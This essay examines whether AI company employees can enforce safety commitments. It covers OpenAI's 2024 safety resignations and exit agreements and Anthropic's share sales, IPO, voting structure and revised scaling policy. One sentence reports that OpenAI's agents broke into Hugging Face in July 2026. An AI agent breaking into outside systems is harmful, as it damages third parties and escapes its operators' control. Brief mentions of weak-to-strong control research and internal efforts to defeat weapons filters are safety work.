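Winning saved the share sale for OpenAI's staff, but Anthropic's staff could lose money if they won, because pausing training or holding back a model would probably lower the company's value. If a pause cut the share price by 10%, a researcher with $4 million of shares to sell would lose $400,000, even if nobody had resigned. Staff would need either to have sold enough shares already or to care enough about the commitment to accept the loss.

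Anthropic employees who threatened to resign over safety would probably also have fewer allies. Microsoft, the investors and most of OpenAI's executives wanted what the letter demanded. In a dispute over a costly safety measure, investors would have reason to side with the leaders, and the executives might be the people who had broken the promise. Rivals would gladly hire whoever left. But Microsoft offered OpenAI's staff the chance to keep working together under the leader they wanted back, which was more useful than jobs alone. The equivalent for Anthropic's staff would be a backer who announced, before the leaders made their final decision, that it would fund the same team under the commitment Anthropic was dropping.

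Another difficulty is that only a few people at Anthropic might know that a required safeguard was missing, whereas all of OpenAI's staff learned of Altman's dismissal within hours. Those few would be in much the same position as OpenAI's directors, who had private evidence of misconduct and asked everyone else to trust them. The Anthropic employees would need to be able to show their colleagues the evidence quickly.

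Anthropic's leaders are less likely to be surprised by a staff revolt than Sutskever was. The Amodeis were talking to OpenAI's board that weekend and then watched it fall. But they saw employees unite to protect a popular chief executive and a valuable company, which gives them little reason to expect one against themselves over a policy document.

Anthropic's leaders may have more reason to fear a staff revolt against safety measures than one in support of them. If they announced a long pause for safety reasons just before a share sale, and a richer company offered jobs to everyone who objected, Anthropic's staff would be in nearly the same position as OpenAI's staff on the morning of the letter.

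## The OpenAI safety resignations of 2024

The OpenAI staff who threatened to leave in November 2023 acted together and got their chief executive back. Over the following year, many of OpenAI's safety researchers left, but one or two at a time and without making a joint demand.

### Who left and where they went

William Saunders resigned from OpenAI on 15 February 2024. He had worked on Superalignment, a team set up in July 2023 to find ways to control AI systems more capable than all humans combined. At first he declined to give a reason, but that summer he said he hadn't wanted to end up working for "the Titanic of AI". Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had joined in 2022, quit in April. He was "losing confidence" that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI, according to a post quoted in *OpenAI changes exit contracts so employees can leave without having equity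 revoked* (Davies, 2024). He later founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development.

Superalignment's two leaders left in mid-May. Ilya Sutskever announced his departure on Tuesday 14 May without saying why. He later founded Safe Superintelligence, which raised $1 billion in late 2024 (Fortune, 2026). Jan Leike followed him almost immediately with a post that read, in full, "I resigned" (Fortune, 2024). That Friday he explained that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He ended his posts by telling the remaining staff that he was counting on them to change the company's culture (Goldman, 2024). He then joined Anthropic (*OpenAI 2024-2025*, 2026).

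John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, moved to Anthropic in August to focus on alignment. He said that OpenAI's leaders had supported alignment work and that he wasn't leaving for lack of support. Miles Brundage, the senior adviser for AGI readiness, left in October after six years. He wanted to publish more freely and work on policy from outside the industry, and he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier company was ready for AGI. Brundage had been among the first to sign the letter demanding Altman's return, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*.

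### How many left

The best-known figure comes from Kokotajlo, who said in August 2024 that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained (Goldman 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). By that count, about 14 people, or 47%, had left. Later accounts, including Obsolete's, reported this as more than half.

Kokotajlo's figure is an estimate. He had left four months earlier, though he still had friends at the company, and someone else might have defined "AGI safety" differently. The figure leaves out people who worked on the safety of current models, and it doesn't seem to count new recruits. OpenAI gave no figure of its own. Kokotajlo also said he couldn't speak to everyone's reasons, and Schulman's statement is another reason not to treat all 14 departures as protests.

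Even so, the change was large for a company growing so fast. OpenAI had 770 employees in November 2023 and about 1,700 a year later, by Obsolete's count. Kokotajlo's figure of 30 would have been about 4% of the 2023 staff, and his figure of 16 about 1% of the 2024 staff.

### The exit agreements

Anyone who wanted to criticise OpenAI after leaving had to risk a great deal of money. On 17 May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI made departing employees sign away the right to criticise it, for life, or lose equity they had already earned. Even acknowledging the agreement violated it, according to the Vox passage quoted by Futurism. Vox published the documents a few days later.

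OpenAI's equity grant agreement required employees who left to sign a "release of claims" within 60 days to keep their vested units (OpenAI's term for its shares). A release of claims is normally a promise not to sue, so even a careful reader had little reason to worry about it.

The release that OpenAI (2024) sent to people who resigned went much further. They had to promise never to disparage the company to any third party, and to keep the terms secret from everyone except their lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family. If they broke these promises, OpenAI could take back the equity and recover its legal costs. They could still give information to a government agency, but they waived any money they might receive as a result. In return for signing, they received only permission to keep their vested units.

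Employees also had seven days to sign the release before it lapsed. Vox reported that OpenAI refused to give one person an extra week to review it and warned another that not signing could affect their equity.

When one former employee refused to sign and found a lawyer, OpenAI made a different threat, that anyone who didn't sign would be shut out of future tender offers. These were practically the only way to sell OpenAI units, so someone who was shut out could keep their units but never be able to sell them. Former employees already had worse terms. According to Newsio, in at least two tender offers they could sell no more than $2 million each, while current employees could sell up to $10 million.

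Kokotajlo left without signing the nondisparagement agreement. He was prepared to lose equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. Engadget's *OpenAI scraps controversial nondisparagement agreement with employees* mentions a former employee, probably him, who put the loss at several times their family's net worth. The two figures are consistent if the second excludes the equity from net worth, since 85% is nearly six times the remaining 15%.

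### What silence was worth to OpenAI

A company always loses an employee's work when that person resigns. If the person explains publicly what went wrong, the company may also lose recruits, customers and the trust of regulators. The exit agreements let OpenAI avoid most of these additional losses. That lowered the damage from a walkout (C in the leaders' calculation) and probably also its chance (p), since colleagues are less likely to follow someone who leaves quietly.

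If the value of the shares doesn't change, an employee with a typical OpenAI package of $2 million over four years owns $500,000 of it after one year. If they leave quietly then, they forfeit the other $1.5 million, and if they leave and criticise the company, they lose all $2 million. After three years, leaving quietly costs them only $500,000, but leaving and criticising the company still costs $2 million. The extra cost of speaking out has tripled, from $500,000 to $1.5 million. Long-serving employees usually know the most about how a company behaves, and the agreements gave them the strongest reason to say nothing.

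There is some direct evidence that fear of retaliation discouraged people from speaking on the record. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) interviewed about half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team. All of them insisted on anonymity because they feared losing their jobs, their vested equity or both.

### OpenAI gives way on the contracts

OpenAI abandoned the arrangement within a week. The day after Vox's first article, Altman confirmed that the provision existed and said that OpenAI had never used it to take anyone's equity. He wrote that he was "genuinely embarrassed" and hadn't known about it. Vox then published incorporation documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave the company wide powers to cancel vested equity or block its sale. His signature doesn't prove he had read the relevant clauses, but as chief executive he was still responsible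 for them.

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also promised not to enforce the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms, as NBC Bay Area's *OpenAI sends internal memo releasing former employees from controversial exit agreements* reported. Kokotajlo therefore seems to have kept the equity he had been willing to give up. In June OpenAI changed its rules so that current and former staff could take part equally in tender offers, according to another Fortune report (2024).

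Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) quotes the one exception to the release, which was for people whose non-disparagement provision was mutual. According to Roose, Anthropic's founders had agreed to a mutual provision when they left OpenAI, so the release probably didn't cover them.

This is the clearest success of the 2024 departures, although it didn't come from anyone threatening to resign. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign helped bring the agreements to light, and after that OpenAI had little reason to defend them. It gave up almost nothing by dropping the clauses. Every employee who owned equity had an interest in the outcome, including those who weren't especially worried about AI, and anyone could read the clauses for themselves.

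### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo and Saunders, and the other two came from Google DeepMind. Six of the 13 signed anonymously. They wrote that AI might entrench inequality or even cause human extinction, and they asked companies to make four promises: to stop using contracts or financial penalties to prevent criticism about risks; to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body; to support a culture of open criticism; and not to retaliate against staff who make confidential information about risks public after other channels have failed.

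The last request is by far the hardest for a company to accept, because employees would decide for themselves when internal channels had failed, and a mistaken employee could expose security weaknesses or trade secrets. But a company that agrees only to the other three can still discipline an employee whose concern it ignored.

Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* questioned the campaign. Kokotajlo accused OpenAI of "recklessly racing" to be first, yet the letter described no specific incident that an outsider could check. This was a real weakness, though partly because former staff still had to protect OpenAI's confidential information, even after it released them from promises not to criticise it.

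OpenAI had conceded most of the first request before the letter appeared. In July 2024 anonymous whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, that OpenAI's agreements, among other things, made staff waive their right to a reward for reporting wrongdoing. The letter's ideas made more progress in law. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, protects certain employees of frontier AI companies who report catastrophic risks, and requires the largest developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. The law protects reports made to the authorities or within the company, but not to the press.

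### The computing power that never came

OpenAI conceded much less on the safety work itself. When it launched Superalignment, it promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Kahn's sources said the team never got close to this. It received a far smaller share in the quarterly budgets, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. The team still published research on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but a source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

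The wording of the promise made a breach hard to prove. One source said that nobody told the team whether the promise meant 20% each year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% at first with most of the total in the final year. On the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing for three years and still have been on schedule. After ten months, OpenAI dissolved the team, which left no team to receive the computing power, and told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was moving them to other parts of the company.

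Altman and Brockman replied to Leike that OpenAI needed to keep raising the level of its safety work. They put more weight on testing the models it was building than on theories about how to make later ones safe, which is a defensible approach to safety research. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, accepted that critics had good reason for scepticism but suggested that moving safety researchers into the main research division might help, since they would at least be closer to the people building the models. None of this explains why the earlier team did not get what OpenAI had promised it.

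OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee in late May. VentureBeat notes that it included many of the company's directors, and that OpenAI announced it along with the news that it was training its next frontier model. Altman was a member at first. In September OpenAI made it an independent board committee, without Altman and with the power to delay a release. Its chair was Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who had joined the board in August. In 2020 Dario Amodei had asked for the safety team to have a similar power. OpenAI now gave it to directors, who depend on the company's staff for much of what they know about a model. The resignations probably contributed to this change, though OpenAI was under pressure from several directions that summer.

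By the six conditions of leverage, the safety staff were in a weak position. They had good places to go, and Anthropic in particular was eager to hire them. But the promise was vague and the exit agreements were expensive to defy. "It's not been like a coordinated thing," Kokotajlo told Goldman, and his impression was that people were "individually giving up". There is no public sign that the team warned OpenAI's leaders it would leave if the computing power didn't arrive. Losing them did OpenAI little visible harm. The company more than doubled its staff in the year after the letter, and in October 2024 investors valued it at $157 billion, up from $86 billion in the share sale that the November crisis had interrupted.

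### Did the departures weaken the staff who stayed?

The Superalignment team's experience seems to support Hirschman's prediction that exit weakens voice. Kahn's sources said that when Sutskever left, the team lost the only member with enough standing inside OpenAI to argue successfully for its share of computing power. Kokotajlo feared that each sceptic's departure would also make the remaining sceptics look a little more eccentric. He told Goldman that what counts as a reasonable view at a company depends on what most people there think and on their incentives.

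The order of events complicates this, because the safety staff had already lost much of their influence when they began to leave, and that loss was one of their reasons for going. Sutskever stopped working at OpenAI in November 2023, six months before he formally resigned, because he had voted to dismiss Altman and lost. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage of computing power worsened after that crisis, while one said it had existed from the start. Kokotajlo thought there was "no turning back" once the directors most concerned with safety had lost their seats.

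One of the most cited examples of OpenAI's haste needs the same care. Sources told Fortune (2024) that staff had only nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch. OpenAI launched the model on 13 May, the day before Sutskever and Leike announced that they were leaving. The short test may help explain why people left, but it cannot have resulted from the two leaders' resignations.

OpenAI continued to break up its safety teams afterwards. It disbanded Brundage's AGI Readiness team when he left in October 2024 and moved its members to other teams. In February 2026 it dissolved Mission Alignment, a six-person team that had tried for 16 months to turn safety principles into daily practice, according to Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers* (2026). Three dissolutions in under two years must have made it harder for any safety team to gain the standing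 Sutskever once had, although a company can reorganise its safety work without doing less of it.

By 2026, however, OpenAI again employed safety researchers who criticised it in public under their own names. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes one of them, Tomek Korbak, who wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. After OpenAI's agents broke into the software company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records. Korbak and his colleagues were central to that investigation, but OpenAI dismissed him and two others that autumn. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information, which the researchers called a pretext (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

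Hirschman's prediction therefore fits OpenAI in 2024 better than OpenAI in 2026. The Nigerian railways couldn't easily replace the customers who cared most about good service, but an AI company can hire new researchers who worry about safety. Some of them will speak up, though they may lack their predecessors' influence. The break-in is weak evidence either way, since OpenAI's systems had become far more capable in two years and a larger safety staff might not have prevented it.

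### Influence from outside

Those who resigned can reply that they had little influence left to lose and gained some outside the company. Kokotajlo thought he had probably done some good at OpenAI, but he regretted not leaving sooner. Once free to speak, he helped expose the exit agreements and organise the "Right to Warn" letter, and Saunders testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2024. Brundage later started a nonprofit that argues for independent audits of AI companies. Insiders' accounts also contributed to "The OpenAI Files", a critical report on the company's leadership and safety culture that two watchdog groups compiled and Fortune (2025) covered.

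The new companies are a less convincing part of this reply. Safe Superintelligence had to compete for staff with much richer companies, and it lost co-founder Daniel Gross to Meta. Leike and Schulman strengthened Anthropic's safety research but also strengthened one of OpenAI's main competitors. Whether that made the world safer depends largely on whether Anthropic keeps its own commitments.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most powerful models. In August 2024 Kokotajlo and Saunders wrote to the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, that the company's complaints did "not seem in good faith". Kokotajlo told Goldman that OpenAI's opposition betrayed a 2022 plan in which companies would make voluntary commitments that legislators would then use as a template. The AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun did not think the bill deserved support. They considered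 the fear of human extinction overhyped and argued that laws based on it would stifle useful work.

California's governor vetoed SB 1047 that September, but SB 53, also by Wiener, became law a year later and carries out part of the plan Kokotajlo described. Many people campaigned for such a law, and the former OpenAI employees deserve only a small share of the credit. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. The fines are tiny compared with what frontier companies spend on computing, and developers may still rewrite the framework if they publish their reasons. But a researcher who sees a company break its published framework can now report it to the state's attorney general, an option the Superalignment team didn't have over the missing 20%.

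## Anthropic's share sales and stock market listing

Like OpenAI's staff, Anthropic's employees long depended on share sales that the company arranged. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and once the lock-up ends, someone who leaves can sell vested shares there without the company's permission. But the shares have become so valuable that a researcher partway through a vesting schedule may have to give up tens of millions of dollars to resign.

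### Two sales before the listing

In 2025 Anthropic offered to buy back shares from current and former employees who had worked there for at least two years. Each could sell up to 20% of their shares, capped at $2 million, at the $61.5 billion valuation set in that March's funding round. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*, citing The Information, put the buyback's total at several hundred million dollars. The company had just over 800 employees at the time.

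The $2 million cap affected only people with more than $10 million in shares. Someone with $3 million could sell $600,000 worth, enough to live on for a few years but probably not enough to retire. Former employees could also take part, so people who had already resigned over a safety concern did not lose this chance to sell.

The second sale ran from February to April 2026, at a valuation of about $350 billion. Anthropic sought up to $6 billion of sales but fell short because staff held on to their shares.

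Employees who kept their shares until the listing made large gains. *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), a German market report, gives share prices of $5.61 in early 2025 and $25.91 in early 2026, adjusted for a later split. Anthropic listed at $83. Someone who sold the full $2 million in the 2025 buyback gave up shares that would have been worth about $30 million at the listing price.

### The listing and the lock-up

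Anthropic made its filing public on 26 October 2026 and priced its shares on 18 November, above the $70 to $78 range it had given investors. The shares opened the next day at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The following Tuesday they opened at $82.91, just below the listing price.

Reported values of the company differ because they include different shares. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) gives $1.3 trillion at the first day's close, or $1.8 trillion "fully diluted", which includes shares the company may still have to issue, such as those it has promised to staff. At the listing price, the fully diluted value was about $1.5 trillion.

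Employees cannot sell all their shares at once. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, they could sell 10% on the first day and can sell another 35% after Anthropic publishes its first quarterly results, early in 2027. The first-day allowance covered up to about 315 million shares, including those of former employees. These were worth $26 billion at the listing price, more than four times what Anthropic had sought to sell that spring.

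Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* gives the full schedule from the prospectus, with further releases in December, January and February. Those releases seem to be mainly for shareholders other than staff, since Mint mentions only two openings for staff, but the two accounts don't fully match. The largest release, of about 3 billion shares, comes after the results for the first quarter of 2027, or on 17 May at the latest. The founders must wait up to a year to sell most of their shares, though they may sell up to 29% from the date of the largest release.

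After the two openings, most employees must sell through a "10b5-1 plan", named after an American rule on insider trading. Companies usually require these plans only of senior staff. Employees commit in advance to the number of shares, the price and the date. They can set up a plan only in a five-day period around each quarter's results, and many must then wait 60 days before the first sale.

This could delay a resignation. A researcher who discovers a breach just after one of these periods, and wants more cash before leaving, might wait three months for the next period and then two more for the first sale. A group secretly planning a walkout would have a worse problem, because American law does not protect a trading plan adopted by someone who holds important private information, and the coming walkout might well count as such information. Members of the group would be safer relying on money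 they already had, or on plans they had set up earlier for ordinary reasons.

It is unclear whether the rule binds former employees. If it doesn't, resigning could be the quicker way to sell vested shares.

The rule may also help staff notice a breach. Teresa Greenip, a wealth manager who advises Anthropic employees, told Business Insider that it could make executives freer to discuss sensitive internal matters, because employees could not trade on what they heard. She was talking mainly about business information, but that includes decisions to train or release a model.

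### What leaving would cost

Suppose a researcher received a $4 million equity grant in early 2025, and half of it has vested. This example uses real share prices.

| | Price per share | Value of the unvested half |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | $5.61 | $2.0 million |
| Late summer 2025 | $14.10 | $5.0 million |
| Early 2026 | $25.91 | $9.2 million |
| Early summer 2026 | $58.90 | $21.0 million |
| Listing, November 2026 | $83.00 | $29.6 million |

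Anthropic issued many new shares between early 2025 and the listing, so each share now represents a smaller part of the company. The valuation rose about 24-fold over that period, while the price of a share rose about 15-fold. Scaling the grant by valuation would therefore overstate its value, giving about $11 million at a valuation of $350 billion and about $49 million at $1.5 trillion.

The researcher would forfeit $29.6 million, at the listing price, by resigning. If the grant vests evenly over four years, each extra month at Anthropic is worth about $1.2 million, which is more than most people earn in a decade. That makes it tempting to put off resigning, even for someone who has decided to leave eventually, because a month's delay rarely seems to matter much.

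The vested half is also worth $29.6 million, and the researcher keeps it after leaving. By early 2027 they could have sold 45% of it for about $13.3 million before tax, if the price stayed at $83. The unvested shares would still be worth $29.6 million, but someone who already has $13 million needs that money far less than someone with none. For people who have already sold many of their shares, having the cash probably affects the decision to leave more than the larger forfeit does, unless they have come to think of the unvested shares as theirs.

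The researcher would still hold $16.3 million in vested shares after leaving, so a 10% fall in the share price would cost them $1.6 million. One resignation would hardly move the price of a trillion-dollar company, so this risk matters mainly to a group large enough to lower the price significantly, and a threat from a group that large might also work.

The cost of resigning depends largely on when someone joined. A person who arrived in 2021, when the first investors paid the equivalent of 26 cents a share, would have finished vesting an ordinary four-year grant by 2025. Unless Anthropic has since given them large new grants, they can leave with a fortune and forfeit little. A new recruit who left halfway through vesting a $4 million grant priced at $83 a share would forfeit only $2 million if the share price had not changed. People who joined between about 2023 and 2025 face the largest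 losses, because they hold unvested shares granted at low prices. Some researchers have still accepted the loss, including Jacob Coxon, who left in September 2026 before his shares vested.

### Why staff kept their shares in spring 2026

The unfilled sale does not necessarily show devotion to Anthropic, because even an employee who cared only about money had good reason to keep their shares. The share price had risen more than fourfold in a year, and a stock market listing was a realistic prospect. Employees who had sold in 2025 had already missed out on later gains.

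An employee who planned to donate might also have kept the shares for tax reasons and given them away later. Selling shares in the United States can bring a large tax bill, while people who give appreciated shares to charity can often avoid tax on the gain.

Like Anthropic's staff, OpenAI's staff left a large part of a share offer unused, so devotion to a safety mission is even less necessary to explain the unsold shares. In October 2025, a year and a half after many of OpenAI's safety researchers had lost faith in its leaders, current and former staff sold $6.6 billion of the up to $10.3 billion in shares that the company had authorised for sale, at a valuation of $500 billion. CNBC reported that people inside OpenAI took the low participation as a vote of confidence in the company's prospects.

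Confidence in the share price most likely explains most of the shares that Anthropic's staff kept. Some staff surely felt attached to the company too, but only someone very detached from it would have sold a rising share early just to make a point.

The sale also doesn't show how staff would act after a breach. They decided whether to sell while expecting the company to carry on much as before, and a broken commitment might change their view of its leaders and prospects. Employees who kept their vested shares could still resign, because they would own those shares after leaving. The unfilled sale does suggest that many employees were in no hurry for cash, so more of them could probably afford to resign than the number of sellers implies.

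### Does equity keep people?

Research on other companies suggests that equity delays departures more than it prevents them. *The Option to Quit* (Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep, 2018) studied companies that made large grants of stock options to ordinary employees. Fewer people left in the first years after a grant, but in the third year departures rose by about as much as they had fallen in the earlier years combined. Many people had apparently waited to collect their options before leaving.

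Going public also seems to make a company's most inventive people more likely to leave. In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015), Bernstein compared American companies that went public with others that filed to do so and then withdrew. Companies that choose to list may differ from those that don't, so he isolated the effect of listing by using swings in the Nasdaq index after each filing, which affect the decision but have little to do with the company's research. Listing led skilled inventors to leave and made those who stayed less productive, although the companies also attracted new inventors.

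Anthropic may therefore lose a noticeable number of researchers in 2027 even if it keeps every promise, and those departures could make any protest harder to recognise. If 20 people resign the week after they can sell another 35% of their shares, Anthropic's leaders can plausibly say that those employees left because they were rich. A group that wanted its departure to count as a protest would have to give its reason publicly, preferably before the sale.

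Neither study looked at people who thought their employer might cause a catastrophe, so the studies are better evidence of how money affects an employee's decision than of how moral concerns do.

New OpenAI employees now forfeit less equity if they leave early. In 2025 the company shortened its vesting cliff from a year to six months, and in December the Wall Street Journal reported that it was abolishing the cliff altogether, so that new employees would take risks without fearing dismissal before their first shares vested. A recruit who discovers after three months that OpenAI is breaking its promises can now leave with some equity, though most of the grant will not have vested.

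OpenAI's staff have a harder time selling their shares. The Paypers expects the company to list in 2027 at the earliest, and throughout 2026 staff have still needed OpenAI to arrange sales. OpenAI promised in 2024 to treat former staff equally, but it still decides whether and when to hold a sale. Once Anthropic's lock-up ends, its former employees will be able to sell on the stock market without relying on such a promise.

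### Pledges to give the money away

An employee who intends to give their shares away has less to lose personally by resigning, and Anthropic has many such employees. Amodei wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars and that the company had committed to matching their donations. The seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*.

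But a pledge can also give a conscientious person a reason to stay. Suppose the researcher with $29.6 million in unvested shares has promised half of them to charity, and Anthropic would match the gift dollar for dollar. By resigning, the researcher would personally lose $14.8 million, and the charities would lose $29.6 million, half of it from Anthropic's match. If the money would have bought malaria nets or paid for independent AI safety research, that is a serious loss even to a researcher who cares little about their own wealth.

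The researcher could answer that unvested shares were not theirs to promise, and that if Anthropic could keep people by matching their donations, it could keep them through almost any breach. This seems right as a general policy, but it would be hard to follow when the sum is large and the breach looks small. Staff could lessen the problem by transferring vested shares to a charitable fund early, since resigning later would not reverse the transfer. Anthropic could lessen it further by guaranteeing the match on shares that had vested before someone left.

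The founders' pledge has a similar double effect. If breaking a commitment raised the value of a founder's stake from $20 billion to $22 billion, the founder would keep only $400 million of the gain and give away $1.6 billion. That weakens the selfish motive for a breach, but a founder who expects to do a great deal of good with the $1.6 billion may find the breach easier to justify. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that the company also plans to commit 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund. That would give people at Anthropic another unselfish reason to want a high share price.

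Amodei has reportedly worried about how wealth might affect his staff's commitment to the mission, and Anthropic has reportedly asked job candidates how they would feel if their shares fell to zero. The question probably discourages a few people who want only money. The company can't learn much about the rest from their answers, since every candidate can guess the right answer and has no shares yet. The question also tests whether people would accept a loss caused by the company's choices. A candidate could sincerely be willing to accept that loss and still never give up shares to oppose those choices.

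### Who votes, and on what

The listing gave employees a vote as well as a market for their shares. Anthropic created Class E stock for employees other than the founders. These shares pay nothing and carry votes only on "certain limited matters". How much they could help someone defend a safety commitment depends partly on who holds the other votes.

The founders control most stockholder decisions through a company of their own, which owns a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes. Each founder still in that company has one vote on how to use the share, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains, so any four of the seven can outvote all other shareholders combined. But the Long-Term Benefit Trust, not the founders, elects and can remove a majority of the directors. The trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic.

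Class E seems to matter mainly in a dispute between the founders and the Trust. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) relayed a pre-filing report that employees would have tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. On thezvi's reading of the filing itself, the founders can overrule the Trust only if the employees join them.

This could give staff a veto in one situation. Suppose Anthropic's leaders wanted to drop a required safeguard, the trustees objected and began replacing directors, and the founders tried to overrule them. If employees refused to support the founders, the Trust's decision would stand. Employees could do this without resigning or forfeiting any shares, so they would give up far less than in a walkout.

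The vote would not help in most other situations. If the trustees accepted the breach, employees would have no dispute to decide. The leaders can also revise the RSP without asking stockholders. Nothing suggests that Class E holders can propose a vote of their own, demand information about a training run or restore a promise the company has dropped. thezvi also thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. If so, it may not start the kind of dispute in which staff would have some power.

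The employees might also side with the founders. The vote belongs to staff in general, including people in sales and finance, and many of them might oppose trustees who wanted a long pause that would lower the share price.

Resigning probably means losing this vote, since the shares are for employees. Safety researchers who resigned in protest would therefore leave the decision to colleagues who minded the breach less, as Hirschman would have predicted. Founders' departures could also end the staff's vote, along with the founders' own control. If the number of founders at the company stays below three for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic cancels the Class F and Class E shares without payment.

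### Would a falling share price move the founders?

The founders own about 10% of Anthropic, worth roughly $150 billion at the listing price, so a walkout that lowered the price by 10% would cost them about $15 billion on paper. They sold 23.65 million shares in the listing, about 1.4% of their holdings. Amodei sold about $280 million worth. Most of the founders' holdings will stay exposed to the share price until at least spring 2027.

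Staff will be able to sell a large part of their vested shares a few months before the founders can sell any more of theirs. Between the first results of 2027 and the founders' release date, no later than 17 May, employees could have cash from share sales while the founders still had nearly everything at stake. On financial grounds alone, a threat to resign would probably be most credible during this period.

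The share price is still a weak way to put pressure on the founders. From its first close to the following Tuesday's opening, Anthropic's stock fell by about 15%, which took nearly $190 billion off the value of its shares. This happened without a walkout, and the company carried on. The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026) puts Anthropic's cash at about $230 billion after the listing and reports that the company probably won't need to sell new shares for the foreseeable future. Investors who blamed the founders for a walkout could sell their stock but could not vote the founders out.

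The same protection would let the founders keep an expensive promise when investors wanted them to break it. Anthropic's filing warns that its structure may lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. On listing day, Amodei promised that Anthropic would "not bend to either business or political pressure". However, thezvi thinks the filing understates the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

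Founders who want to keep a commitment are therefore unusually free to do so. But if at least four of the seven wanted to break one, a fall in the share price would probably not stop them. Employees would have to threaten to withhold something that $230 billion could not quickly replace, such as the work needed to build the next model.

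## Two Anthropic commitments tested in February 2026

On Tuesday 24 February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause if required safeguards were not ready. The same day, the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company until Friday to drop another safety commitment, its two limits on how the military could use Claude, and the company refused.

### What the pause commitment required

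Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) tied sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), to capability thresholds. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models were becoming too capable for its safeguards, in a passage the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. In May 2025 Anthropic activated the third level, ASL-3, which includes protection against theft of its models and filters to stop them from helping with chemical and biological weapons.

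The promise always had an exception, which Williams and Freund trace through the policy's versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. At first Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version was much broader, and let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own systems, and press the American government to regulate.

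Under version 3.0, Anthropic still promises at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its rivals do. But it now treats security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves as an industry-wide recommendation. It would consider a delay if it had a significant lead, or if there were strong evidence that all the leading developers had robust safeguards. If rivals are moving ahead with weaker safeguards, Anthropic "will not necessarily delay", as quoted in Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy*.

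To make up for the change, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining why it went ahead with its models, and keeps a public Frontier Safety Roadmap of non-binding goals. One goal was to build an internal method of defeating its own weapons filters that worked as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to try. Anthropic says it finished this in October 2026, almost three months early. So Anthropic can meet a goal without the threat of a pause, though it both set this goal and judged the result.

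### Why Anthropic dropped it

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" while competitors carried on. The new policy, as Landymore quotes it, similarly argues that if careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Kaplan denied that the company was making a U-turn.

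Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, was more worried about the old promise's effect on Anthropic's judgement. He had worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such policies, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began pushing for the change a month later. By his account, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that their models would cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the models from state-backed thieves by then without pausing, possibly for years. Everyone involved therefore had a strong motive to find that a model was still below the threshold. Karnofsky had felt that pressure himself, though he did not think the company had yet made an unreasonable call.

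He also expected a long period in which Anthropic could neither show that its models were safe nor persuade anyone else that they were dangerous. He thought a company that stopped alone then would look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and recruit.

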